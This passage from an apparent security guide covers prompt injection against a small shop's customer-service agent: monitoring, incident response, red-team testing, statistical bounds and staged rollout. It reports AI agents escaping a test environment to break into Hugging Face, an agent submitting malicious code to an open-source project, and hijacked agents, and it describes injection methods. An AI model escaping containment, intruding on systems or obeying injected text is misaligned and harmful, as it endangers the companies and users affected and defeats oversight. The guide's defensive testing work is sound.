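A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. The classifier for false claims of success did better, with half of its flags correct, partly because false claims were common. Its figures imply that they appeared in about 7% of runs.

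Too many false alarms can hide the real ones. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a drill in which its staff attacked two organisations' ordinary networks. According to The Security Gator, one organisation received alerts about the attack but didn't respond, because they were lost among thousands of false alarms, many marked as more severe. The other found the malicious file on each of three workstations and cut the attackers off.

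### How people noticed real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had hijacked the agents. Both companies published unusually full accounts of what they noticed and when.

OpenAI detected its agents' activity within about a day in June, but this achieved little because nobody stopped them. On 26 June, the agents took over an internal server that supplied software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept their access until 5 July, when OpenAI investigated an outage caused by their traffic. OpenAI closed that route and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents began finding a new way onto the internet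 a day later. They compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity about a week later, on 19 July, and started containing it on 20 July.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with a language model that sorts its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the discovery to the correlation of several signals. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, writes for the SANS Institute that the individual probes had been too weak to trigger an escalation. According to the SANS Institute's account of the company's debrief, alerts did go off over the weekend, but at the wrong severity, so they didn't page anyone on call. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

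The incident at Cline, which makes a coding agent, is closer to the shop's situation because it began with a prompt injection flaw. Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, and anyone could hijack it through a report's title. Rizwan (2026) writes in *Post-mortem* that a researcher reported the flaw on 1 January and that Cline acted only when he published it on 9 February. On 17 February, someone used an exposed publishing token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline took about eight hours to replace it and revoke the token. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. The added software was harmless, but the attacker could have added something harmful.

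Signs of the attack were publicly visible 17 days before the release. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a series of test reports that the attacker opened and closed on 31 January.

Outsiders may notice an attack before the operator does. In July, an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test submitted malicious code to an open-source project, and a student examined the code and warned the project (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*). An operator should therefore publish an address for security reports and assign someone to read them.

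Measurements from agents in ordinary use are scarce. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* reports 12 days of live monitoring of a production agent for silent failures. The monitor raised no alarms, so the paper gives no figure for how many of its alarms are correct. It runs once a day, so it should find any problem it can detect within 24 hours, but the trial didn't test this. In a survey by the security vendor Keeper Security, 24% of German companies estimated that they could detect misuse of credentials within minutes, according to Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*.

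None of these sources measures how often monitoring detects a prompt injection in a deployed agent, or how much it shortens the compromise. The evidence for monitoring comes from incidents like these and from long experience with ordinary networks. A hijacked agent may be harder to detect than an intruder on a network, because it uses its own identity and the tools it is permitted to use.

### Stopping the agent, in order

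When an alarm proves real, or is reliable enough to act on without checking, the shop would respond in this order:

1. **Suspend the session.** The harness stops running its tool calls and keeps its contents. Staff then check whether other sessions have read the same text.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** The agent's customer credentials expire after ten minutes, but the harness holds a longer-lived one that it uses to request them. The shop should replace that too if an attacker could have reached it.
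3. **Block outgoing traffic.** The firewall cuts off the agent's machine, in case code that the attacker started is still running.
4. **Disable the tool.** The refund tool stays off for every session until staff know how the attack worked. The agent can continue to draft replies.
5. **Reverse the actions.** Staff cancel refunds that are still on hold, correct order records and delete notes that the agent saved. They can't recall emails, so they write to the people affected.
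6. **Preserve the record.** Staff copy the log and the suspended session to separate storage. They should start before the fifth step, because corrections can overwrite evidence.

Revoking a credential can fail without anyone noticing. In February, Cline's staff deleted the wrong publishing token and then checked a management page that showed no active tokens. The exposed token still worked, and the attacker used it eight days later. Rizwan says Cline now tests the credential itself. Many operators may have little practice revoking credentials. In a survey that the SANS Institute (2026) cites, 74% of organisations ran agents with their own credentials, and 92% didn't replace those credentials at least every 90 days.

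Reversing the damage can require rebuilding whole systems. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff couldn't tell scattered test code from real malware. Similarly, the shop would restore order records from a backup the agent can't reach.

The shop also has to keep its own routines from destroying the record. The harness normally deletes the virtual machine that opens attachments, so a suspension should cancel that deletion. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a job that it says would usually take days. Commercial models refused the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company used an open model on its own machines. An operator that plans to investigate this way should check beforehand that its chosen model will analyse such logs.

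### Automatic stops

A person is usually too slow to stop an agent that an attacker has hijacked. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the intrusion at Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions in roughly 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. An attack on the shop would be much shorter, because the agent could look up an order and email the details in a few seconds. A staff member who answered a page within five minutes would find the session finished.

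The SANS and AWS guidance therefore recommends circuit breakers, rules that suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for anyone to confirm. As Help Net Security describes it, containment then acts on four layers at once:

- identity, by revoking credentials and suspending sessions
- the network, by blocking outgoing traffic
- tools, by disabling access and freezing the agent's state
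- data, by restricting access and recording more detail

These cover most of the shop's first four steps. Software can carry out those steps together, but the order matters when a person has to do them by hand.

An automatic stop is only as reliable as the alarm that triggers it. If the general detector could suspend the whole agent and each restart took ten minutes, 50 false alarms a day would keep it offline for more than eight hours. An attacker could also set off alarms to disrupt the shop's customer service. AWS recommends a tiered response, in which software contains some behaviour immediately and people judge the rest. At the shop, any reading of the canary record could suspend the whole agent, while an unusual number of tool calls would hold only that session's refunds and replies until staff had reviewed them.

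Someone must also be authorized in advance to stop the agent. Otherwise, the employee who sees the alert may hesitate to interrupt work that matters to the business. The post-mortem that Lee co-wrote calls for named owners with advance permission to shut an agent down. The shop's owner could let any member of staff suspend the agent without asking, since a mistaken suspension would mean a few hours of answering email by hand.

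### Timing the response

The guidance proposes measuring attack surface minutes, the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. An operator can estimate its response time with a drill. The SANS Institute asks security teams whether anyone would be paged within an hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

The shop could find out by having a tester trigger the canary alarm at that hour from a test session. The tester records when the alarm goes off, when the harness suspends the session and when a person responds, then tries to use the revoked credential. If the credential still works, the shop has the same fault Cline had.

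## Testing the complete agent before release

The shop's assurance case lists evidence the shop still has to produce, including the results of sending attack emails to a copy of the agent set up with invented customers. The shop has to run these tests itself or pay someone to do so, because no developer has tested its combination of model, instructions, tools and safeguards.

### Why the developer's results don't carry over

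The same model can be secure in one product and vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, an attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts.

A single setting can also greatly change how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's computer-use tests without safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 2.25% of attempts with extended thinking on and 6.04% with it off. An operator who turned thinking off to save money could nearly triple the success rate of attacks.

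Testing the complete agent can reveal weaknesses outside the model, such as tools with more access than they need. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration assistant that the consultancy built for booking holidays in Cornwall, protected only by instructions and a filter on users' messages. The security company DeepKeep attacked it through its public address, without seeing the code, and reported nine problems. The assistant disclosed booking details of a supposed third party, inserted false records and added a column to the hotel database, among other things. A booking tool doesn't need permission to change a database's structure, but nobody had removed it. Because Milliman deliberately gave the demonstration few protections, the nine problems don't show how a typical agent would perform.

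### Scenarios and injection points

The shop starts by working out what would make each claim in its assurance case false. Each scenario has an ordinary task, a place for the attack text and a test for success.

| Claim | Ordinary task | Where the attack text goes | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No customer's data reaches another person | Answer a question about a late parcel | The body of the email | The test mail server receives another invented customer's address |
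| No customer's data reaches another person | Confirm a gift order | The gift message in the order record | The same |
| Improper refunds stay within £200 a day | Handle a day's damage claims | Attachments to several emails | The test payment account pays out more than £200 in improper refunds |
| Customers never receive a message that an attacker wrote | Reply to a delivery question | The delivery note | The reply contains the tester's phone number |

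The attacker's goal in a test should be close to the agent's normal work. For their competition, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to the agent's task, such as marking an important email as read while sorting mail. An attack that seeks an undeserved refund is a harder test of the shop's agent than one that orders it to delete a server, because deleting servers has nothing to do with its job.

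Testers should put attack text in every field that the inventory lists as open to outsiders, and nowhere else. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, could otherwise earn its reward by altering things a real attacker couldn't reach, so OpenAI automatically rejects such attacks.

Some scenarios should run over two sessions. In Milliman's example, a hotel owner added a false safety notice to the hotel's own database entry. When another customer later asked about rooms, the assistant replied that the rival hotels had lost their licences. A filter on customers' messages couldn't have caught this because the customer's question was harmless.

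The tester also has to confirm that the agent read the attack text. Anthropic selected its browser scenarios so that the model always encountered the attack. If the shop's harness cuts off long emails and the attack text is at the end, the attack fails for a reason a real attacker could easily work around.

### Checking what the agent did

A program should decide whether each attack succeeded by checking the test payment account, the test mail server and the order records, not the agent's report of what it did.

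An agent's message can itself cause harm. According to Milliman, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 made Air Canada honour a fare that its chatbot had invented. The shop's program should therefore also check for replies that promise a sum the shop didn't pay. No simple program can detect every misleading reply, so a staff member would read a sample.

### Measuring usefulness at the same time

The shop should also test the agent on a hundred or so ordinary emails from the past month, with the names changed, and count how many it handles correctly. The shop should count completed requests in the attack tests too, since an agent may resist an injection but abandon the customer's request.

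Narisetty and colleagues also propose measuring how often the system asks for approval and how much extra work its checks create. The shop should record attacks that end in an approval request separately from those that the software blocks, because the reviewer's decision determines whether the former succeed. A tester who knows that every request is suspicious can't show how a busy employee would respond.

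The shop has to set its pass marks before it sees the results, and base them on its own losses. Milliman required a firewall from DeepKeep to miss fewer than 10% of attacks and block fewer than 10% of legitimate requests. It passed, missing 6% and blocking 4%. At those rates, if the shop received 300 hostile emails and 3,000 ordinary ones a month, the firewall would let 18 hostile emails through to the agent and hold up 120 ordinary ones. DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the result, and the test covered only users' messages, so it wouldn't have included the false hotel notice.

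### Switching safeguards off

The shop first tests the agent with every safeguard on and uses that result to decide on release. It then repeats the test on the isolated copy, once with each safeguard off on its own and once with all of them off. With four safeguards, that makes six runs.

Extra runs with safeguards turned off help the shop interpret the main run. If no attack succeeds even with all the safeguards off, the attacks were too weak to test them. If turning off the guardrail makes no difference, it adds no protection against these attacks, though it may still delay honest customers. If attacks start to succeed when one safeguard is off, the agent depends on that safeguard, and the shop should find out what happens when it crashes.

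Small differences in attack success rates may be due to chance. In one of Anthropic's computer-use tests of Claude Opus 5, the rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with probes on. That was one more success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic treats it as noise.

### Adapting, fixing and retesting

After each attempt, testers should see what the agent did and any safeguard that stopped them, then try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving human testers the details of every defence in the system. A real attacker may know less, but an operator can't rely on that, especially if it bought its agent from a supplier with hundreds of other customers.

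When an attack succeeds, the shop should fix the cause. If it only blocks the phrase that worked, the agent will pass the same scenario next time, but a reworded attack will probably succeed. To detect this, the shop sets aside about a third of its scenarios before testing begins and uses them only after the fix. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-5.6, training the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half. It also excludes whole kinds of task, such as coding with tools, from the training.

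Each reserved scenario gives a fair result only once. If the agent fails one and the shop uses that failure to design another fix, the shop needs new scenarios for the next retest.

### The hijacking experiments of January 2025

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, published experiments showing how much a fixed attack list can miss. It used AgentDojo to test an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time.

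Red-teamers from the institute and its UK counterpart then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of tasks from AgentDojo's office workspace and tested them on tasks they hadn't used. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the system.

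Repeated attempts at five injected tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. When the institute broke down the 57% by task, it found that the agent often followed injected instructions to run a malicious program but seldom completed a complicated theft of files. The shop should likewise report a rate for each type of loss, because an average of 5% might hide rates of 0% for refunds and 20% for customer data.

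Developers have replaced this model several times, so the rates are out of date. The method is still sound, and it doesn't require a large laboratory. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo and published the improved version.

### Known attacks, automated attackers and people

| Method | What it finds | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Weaknesses that others have already exploited, and faults that an update introduces | New wording, and attacks designed for the shop's own safeguards | A few hours of computing once someone has set it up |
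| Automated adaptive tool | Wording that gets past a particular safeguard | Techniques it wasn't built to try | Hundreds or thousands of model calls per scenario |
| Human testers | Unexpected routes, such as a series of harmless-looking messages | Failures that appear once in thousands of tries | Days of skilled work |

Nasr and colleagues compared three kinds of attack on the same selected set of scenarios and defences. A static attack succeeded in none of the scenarios, an automated search in 69%, and human testers in 100%. The human result combines the efforts of more than 500 competition participants, so a company that hires one tester for two days can't expect the same coverage.

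Adaptive attacks also succeeded far more often than fixed ones against other defences. One defence retrains the model to ignore instructions in outside data. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the automated search succeeded 96% of the time.

In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than people did. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Nasr and colleagues' result, because they used a much simpler search, while OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for the same stage of training its main models. OpenAI also cautions that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

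The shop can't buy GPT-Red, but OpenAI's paper has encouraging results for simpler tools. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did considerably better when it could try attacks on the target first. In a separate experiment, an attacker that revised its attack after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

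Automated tests can still require a lot of resources, so He and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on only 40 cases. GCG, an older search method, makes 256,000 queries to produce a single short string. Attackers built on language models can be much faster. Deep and colleagues built one that extracted all three planted secrets from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds, with the models' default safety settings on.

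The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe offered $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 per successful attack. Few operators could get that price, because most of the 464 participants were working only for the chance of a prize. The figure also excludes the cost of running the event.

Dziemian and colleagues have published the competition's evaluation kit, without the attack texts. An operator can use it to try its own attacks on any model, and can ask the organisers to test a model on the full set of attacks. The kit is useful for comparing models and as a template for writing scenarios. It doesn't contain the shop's tools or refund rules, so it can't replace a test of the shop's agent.

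The shop should begin with known attacks, because they take little effort to run and will expose faults in the test environment. It can then run an automated attacker on every scenario and have a person concentrate on attempts to steal customer data, the loss that would harm it most. *AutoPI* (2026) warns that even an adaptive test can overstate security if it leaves out a technique. The testers should therefore record which techniques they tried as well as the number of attempts.

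### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an attack would break a randomly chosen scenario with probability p. The chance that n independent scenarios all hold is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n.

With auto mode on, Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. The 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3/129, or 2.3%. At that rate, about one in 20 tests of 129 scenarios would still produce no successful attacks.

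| Clean scenarios | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To claim that attacks succeed in fewer than 1% of scenarios, the shop needs about 300 scenarios with no successful attack. If one attack succeeds, it needs about 475 scenarios in total to support the same claim. If the shop fixes the fault, it has to run about 300 new scenarios on the repaired agent, because the other 299 tested the old version.

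Anthropic's testers made ten attempts at each scenario, or 1,290 in all. The ten attempts aren't independent because they share the same task, tools and place for the attack text, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Putting 1,290 into the formula would therefore lower the limit too far, to 0.23%.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that attacks always succeed in 2% of possible scenarios and never succeed in the rest. A test of 129 scenarios would have about a 7% chance (0.98^129) of including none of the vulnerable ones, and extra attempts at the same scenarios wouldn't change that. If instead each of 1,290 attempts had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Opus 5's computer-use results resembled the extreme case, since every successful attack occurred in a single scenario out of 14. Repeated attempts are still worthwhile because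 they reveal scenarios where attacks succeed only occasionally.

Different scenarios can also overlap. The shop could create 300 scenarios by combining four places for attack text, five attacker goals and 15 customer requests. If the agent handles one of those places badly, such as gift messages, all 75 scenarios that use it may fail together. The 300 combinations therefore provide less evidence than 300 unrelated scenarios would.

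The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. In the 2025 experiments, thousands more runs of the old attacks would have given a very precise estimate of their 11% success rate, but the new attacks would still have succeeded 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove the defence is robust.

Even a true rate of 1% would be too high for theft of the customer list, so the shop should rely on the limits on look-ups to protect the list, rather than on a statistical estimate.

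### How testing goes wrong

An attack list goes out of date because developers train their models to resist published attacks. Agents will do better against an old list each year, even if new attacks work as well as ever. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their attack set every quarter for this reason. The shop should date each attack in its list and replace any that no longer work on any current model. It should also run each attack several times, because an attack that worked once can fail the next time.

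In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a language model graded agents' final responses from 0 to 10 and passed those that scored above 7. The organisers based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool such judges, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

When few attacks succeed, one grading error can change the conclusion. OpenAI reran human-written attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, and the only recorded success turned out to be a grading mistake. Someone at the shop should read the record of every apparent success and of a random sample of the apparent failures. Missing a successful attack is more dangerous than recording a false success. If the shop's grading program detects only 80% of successful attacks, 300 scenarios with no recorded success support an upper limit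 on the attack success rate of 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, instead of 1%.

If the test copy has looser permissions than the real agent, attacks will succeed that the real system would stop, and the shop may waste time on them. Tighter permissions are worse because they hide real faults. For example, if someone disables refunds in the test copy to avoid paying out money, every refund attack will fail. The shop should instead connect the refund tool to a test payment account, then send the same direct requests to both systems to confirm that they allow and refuse the same things. It should also make one improper refund by hand in the test copy to check that the program records it as a successful attack.

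Changing an agent's model without retesting it is risky, because a newer model isn't always safer for a given job. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts on Sonnet 5 and 3.70% on the newer Opus 5. Auto mode reduced both rates to zero, but an operator that switched from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 without that protection could have made its agent about four times as easy to hijack.

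Repeating the whole test after every small edit would be too expensive, so the shop could match the retest to the change:

| Change | What the shop reruns |
|---|---|
| New wording in the agent's instructions, or a new refund limit | Direct requests, known attacks and ordinary emails |
| A new tool, or a new field that the agent reads | The same, plus new scenarios with an automated attacker |
| A new model, guardrail or version of the harness | The full test, including human testers |
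| No known change | Direct requests and known attacks, once a month |

The tests run monthly because a supplier may update its product without telling the shop. The shop should also ask whether it can stay on a fixed version of the model until it has tested the next one.

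## Moving from trial to production in stages

An agent that has passed its tests has worked only with invented customers. The shop can learn how it handles real ones without much risk by giving it very little access at first and adding more as evidence comes in. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this kind of phased deployment, with continuing evaluation to decide when to widen or reduce an agent's access.

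### Five stages for the shop

Suppose the shop has grown and now receives 5,000 emails a day. The agent handles 100 of them a day until stage 5, when the number rises gradually. The figures in the table are invented.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Gate to the next stage | Stop condition | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline tests | Handle invented customers on an isolated copy | The harness refuses every forbidden request, and the guardrail stops 41 of 50 attacks that hijack an unprotected copy | The copy reaches a real system | The engineer and the owner |
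| 2. Proposals only | Propose actions for real emails, using last night's copy of the sender's orders. Nothing runs. | Staff took the same action in 95% of 3,000 cases, and at most one of 100 planted attacks led to a harmful proposal | A proposal contains another customer's data | The customer-service manager |
| 3. Reading only, with staff | Look up the sender's live orders and draft replies. Staff send the replies and pay the refunds. | The log shows every look-up, and the harness refuses all planted look-ups of other customers' orders | A look-up returns another customer's order, or the log has a gap | The manager and the engineer |
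| 4. Small refunds with confirmation | Also request refunds of up to £30, which a staff member approves or refuses | Staff refuse 20 of 30 planted bad refunds | Improper refunds exceed £200 in a day, or the agent reads the canary order | The owner |
| 5. Wider use with fewer confirmations | Also pay first claims of up to £30 after a 24-hour delay, without approval | No further stage. The owner renews the approval every three months, after new tests. | As in stage 4 | The owner |

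In stage 2, staff answer the emails as usual and see the agent's proposals only afterwards, so the agreement rate measures how often two independent decisions match. In stage 3, staff read the agent's draft first, and some will accept it just because it is already written.

Several published frameworks use a similar order. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run IT systems, describes a sequence that starts with replaying past incidents, then has the agent investigate live alerts without changing anything, and only later allows supervised actions. *CAGE-1* (2026) defines five readiness levels and advises most companies to begin with agents that summarize approved information or prepare actions for a person to approve. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lists the evidence an operator should collect before each promotion, including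 cost, incidents, overrides and agreement with human decisions. It leaves the thresholds to the operator because they depend on the work.

Teams can also introduce new safeguards in stages. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends that a rule-checking system first log actions, then compute decisions without enforcing them, and then enforce only the rules for well-understood actions. The shop could run a new refund rule for a week without enforcing it to see how many legitimate refunds it would have blocked.

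Different tasks can be at different stages. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill, so the shop's agent might answer delivery questions alone while staff still approve every refund. Some actions should never reach the last stage. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) lets agents that manage cloud systems read freely in production, but requires approval for changes there and forbids deletions. The shop also forbids refunds to a different card at every stage.

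The person who signs off should be accountable for any loss. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests that senior leaders set the permitted uses and limits on data access, while product teams build and test the agent. At the shop, the engineer supplies the evidence, but the owner decides whether the agent can handle money.

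### What sends the agent back

*The Digital Apprentice* requires evidence and a recorded human authorisation for each promotion, but makes demotion automatic when quality drops. This difference suits the shop because a mistaken promotion could compromise customers' privacy, which is worse than the staff time lost to a mistaken demotion.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| The shop wants a new model, guardrail or harness version | The new version starts at stage 1 while the old one stays in service |
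| The supplier changes the model without notice | The whole agent returns to stage 2 until it passes the full test |
| The shop adds a tool or widens a permission | The whole agent repeats the offline tests, and tasks that use the new access start at stage 2 |
| Staff approve too many planted bad refunds | Refunds return to stage 3 |
| The log stops recording some tool calls | The agent returns to stage 2 until the log is complete |
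| An attacker compromises the agent | The harness suspends it, and it restarts at stage 1 after the repair |

The row on logging follows *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, in which an agent returns to read-only work when its monitoring coverage changes or it takes more unsupported actions. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example, the organisation checked an agent's permissions only at the initial deployment, even though other agents came to rely on that agent over time.

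Going back a stage requires enough people to do the work. If a person takes three minutes to answer an email, answering 5,000 emails a day takes 250 hours, the work of more than 30 full-time staff. A shop that has let those staff go can't return to stage 2, even if its rules require it. Before widening the agent's use, a shop should decide which emails could wait and who would answer the rest.

### Expected harm with every layer working

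The shop can estimate how often attacks would do harm at full volume by combining its measures in one calculation. All the inputs below are invented, although 3% is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on a single attempt.

| Step | Assumption | Expected number in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Emails received | 5,000 a day | 150,000 |
| Hostile emails | 1 in 10,000 | 15 |
| Hijacks with no safeguards | 3% of attempts succeed | 0.45 |
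| Hijacks that get past the guardrail | It lets through 30% | 0.135 |
| Hijacks that can do harm | Permissions leave one in five harmful | 0.027 |
| Harmful outcomes | Staff catch half | 0.0135 |

The shop should expect a hijack about every 67 days without safeguards, and a harmful outcome about once every six years with all three layers in place.

The calculation assumes that someone reviews every harmful action, as in stage 4. In stage 5, small first claims skip that review. If every harmful action took this route, the result would double to 0.027, or one every three years, at a cost of £30 each. The shop can accept that in exchange for far fewer approval requests.

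### When the layers fail together

Strictly, each percentage in the calculation should apply only to the attacks that got past the earlier layers:

harmful outcomes = hijacks × P(G) × P(H | G) × P(A | G, H)

G means that the guardrail misses the attack, H that the agent's permissions still allow the attack to do harm, and A that staff approve it. Multiplying 30%, 20% and 50% is correct only if attacks that get past the guardrail are no more likely than others to do harm or to fool staff.

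Attacks that get past one layer are probably more likely to get past the others, because an attack that looks like an honest damage claim is hard for any layer to catch. If the layers' failures overlap as much as these rates allow, every attack that the permissions leave harmful will also get past the guardrail and the reviewer. The combined rate is then 20%, the rate of the strictest layer, and the shop should expect 0.09 harmful outcomes in 30 days, or about one every 11 months.

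A fault in the harness could be worse, because the harness enforces the permissions, sends actions to the guardrail and holds refunds for approval. If an update lets tool calls bypass the harness, all three layers could fail at once, and all of the 0.45 hijacks could do harm.

The estimate of 15 hostile emails also assumes that nobody has singled out the shop. A determined attacker could send 300 in an afternoon. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one does harm is:

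| Protection | Harmful outcomes per attempt | Chance of harm within 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None, with every hijack harmful | 3% | Almost 100% |
| Three layers that fail independently | 0.09% | 24% |
| Three layers that fail together | 0.6% | 84% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

A campaign of this size is also easier to notice than a single email. If the layers fail independently, the guardrail blocks about 23 successful hijacks for every one that does harm. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a circuit breaker that hands the case to a person after repeated denials. The shop could likewise hold all refunds when blocked attempts rise well above the usual number of false alarms.

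### Why a quiet trial proves little

At 100 emails a day, a 30-day trial covers 3,000 emails. If one in 10,000 is hostile, the shop should expect 0.3 hostile emails during the trial and has a 74% chance of receiving none. An agent that obeyed every injection it read would therefore get through about three in four such trials without an incident.

A longer trial doesn't help much. At this volume, the shop would need about 300 days for a 95% chance of receiving even one hostile email. If 3% of hostile emails succeeded, the first hijack would take about nine years on average. Even at full volume with no safeguards, a month would pass without a hijack 64% of the time.

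A trial is much better at revealing ordinary mistakes. If the agent mishandles 1% of emails, staff will have about 30 mistakes to find in 3,000 emails.

To learn about attacks, the shop has to plant some at every gate. Hostile emails alone would hardly test the later layers. Of 100 planted emails, about three would hijack the model and one would get past the guardrail, so the reviewers might not see any of the attacks. The shop should therefore also test each layer separately: the guardrail with attacks known to hijack an unprotected copy, the permissions with requests sent directly to the harness, and the reviewers with planted refunds.

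The pass marks in the stage table are stricter than the assumptions in the calculation because a weak safeguard can do well in a small test by chance. Reviewers who catch only half of bad refunds would refuse at least 20 of the 30 planted in the trial about one time in 20. A guardrail that stops 70% of attacks would stop at least 41 out of 50 about one time in 25. Reviewers may also do better during the trial than afterwards, because the planted refunds make attacks seem more common than they are.

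The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so the shop should hide the planted emails among real mail, with no marker the model can see.

### Anthropic's browser extension

Anthropic widened access to its browser agent, now called Claude in Chrome, over the course of a year. In August 2025, *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a preview for 1,000 Max plan subscribers. Anthropic sought users whose work wasn't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked the agent from financial sites and some other categories, and required it to ask before making purchases or taking other risky actions.

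Anthropic's tests before the preview covered 123 cases in 29 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them, in a mode that skipped most confirmations. The company wanted these rates much closer to zero before it widened access, but didn't name a figure.

Access grew quickly at first, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) and the later announcement of the general release:

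| Date | Who had access | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks |
| 29 September | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Sonnet 4.5 became the default model |
| 15 October | No change | Haiku 4.5 became the default model |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and approval of a whole plan at once |
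| 18 December | All paid plans | Company administrators could restrict sites |
| August 2026 | General release on all paid plans | A classifier could approve actions in place of the user |

Anthropic published a comparison of its original and improved safeguards when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and the reported rates include only attacks that the model encountered.

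| Model | Model alone | First safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The August and November tests differ, so the fall from 23.6% to 13.8% doesn't show a trend. In the November test, the first safeguards reduced successful attacks on Sonnet 4 by about a fifth, and the improved ones reduced them by about 85%. Anthropic said the improvements informed its decision to expand access, but that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk.

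These figures are now out of date. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, newer models resisted every attack in the company's original test, so it switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. On the new test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards available in November 2025. Safeguards that had stopped more than 80% of otherwise successful attacks on the old test stopped only about 5% on the new one. With the current safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

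In November 2025, Anthropic couldn't have used all of the later attacks as a gate because its testers were still finding new ones. But an operator whose agent passed a gate last year shouldn't assume it would pass an updated version today.

The case shows that a company can limit how many people use an agent while it improves the safeguards. When attacks succeeded in about one test in nine, a preview with 1,000 users exposed far fewer people than a general release would have, but each user still faced much the same risk from a hostile page. The shop's stages also limit what the agent can do, so they reduce both the number of people exposed and the harm from each hijack.

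The case doesn't show that staging caused the improvement. There was no comparison group, and much of the work, such as training models and paying red-teamers, could have been done without outside users. However, Anthropic lists real-world monitoring as one source for its attack library, so use of the extension probably contributed something. These announcements don't include the number of users attackers targeted or compromised, or a new security result for the September expansions, one of which gave ten times as many people access after only three weeks.

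When the preview began, Willison called Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen, but he still expected it to fail. He thought it was unreasonable to rely on end users to make good decisions about these risks. A staged release doesn't resolve this problem if users must still judge which sites and actions are safe at each stage.

### Other staged releases

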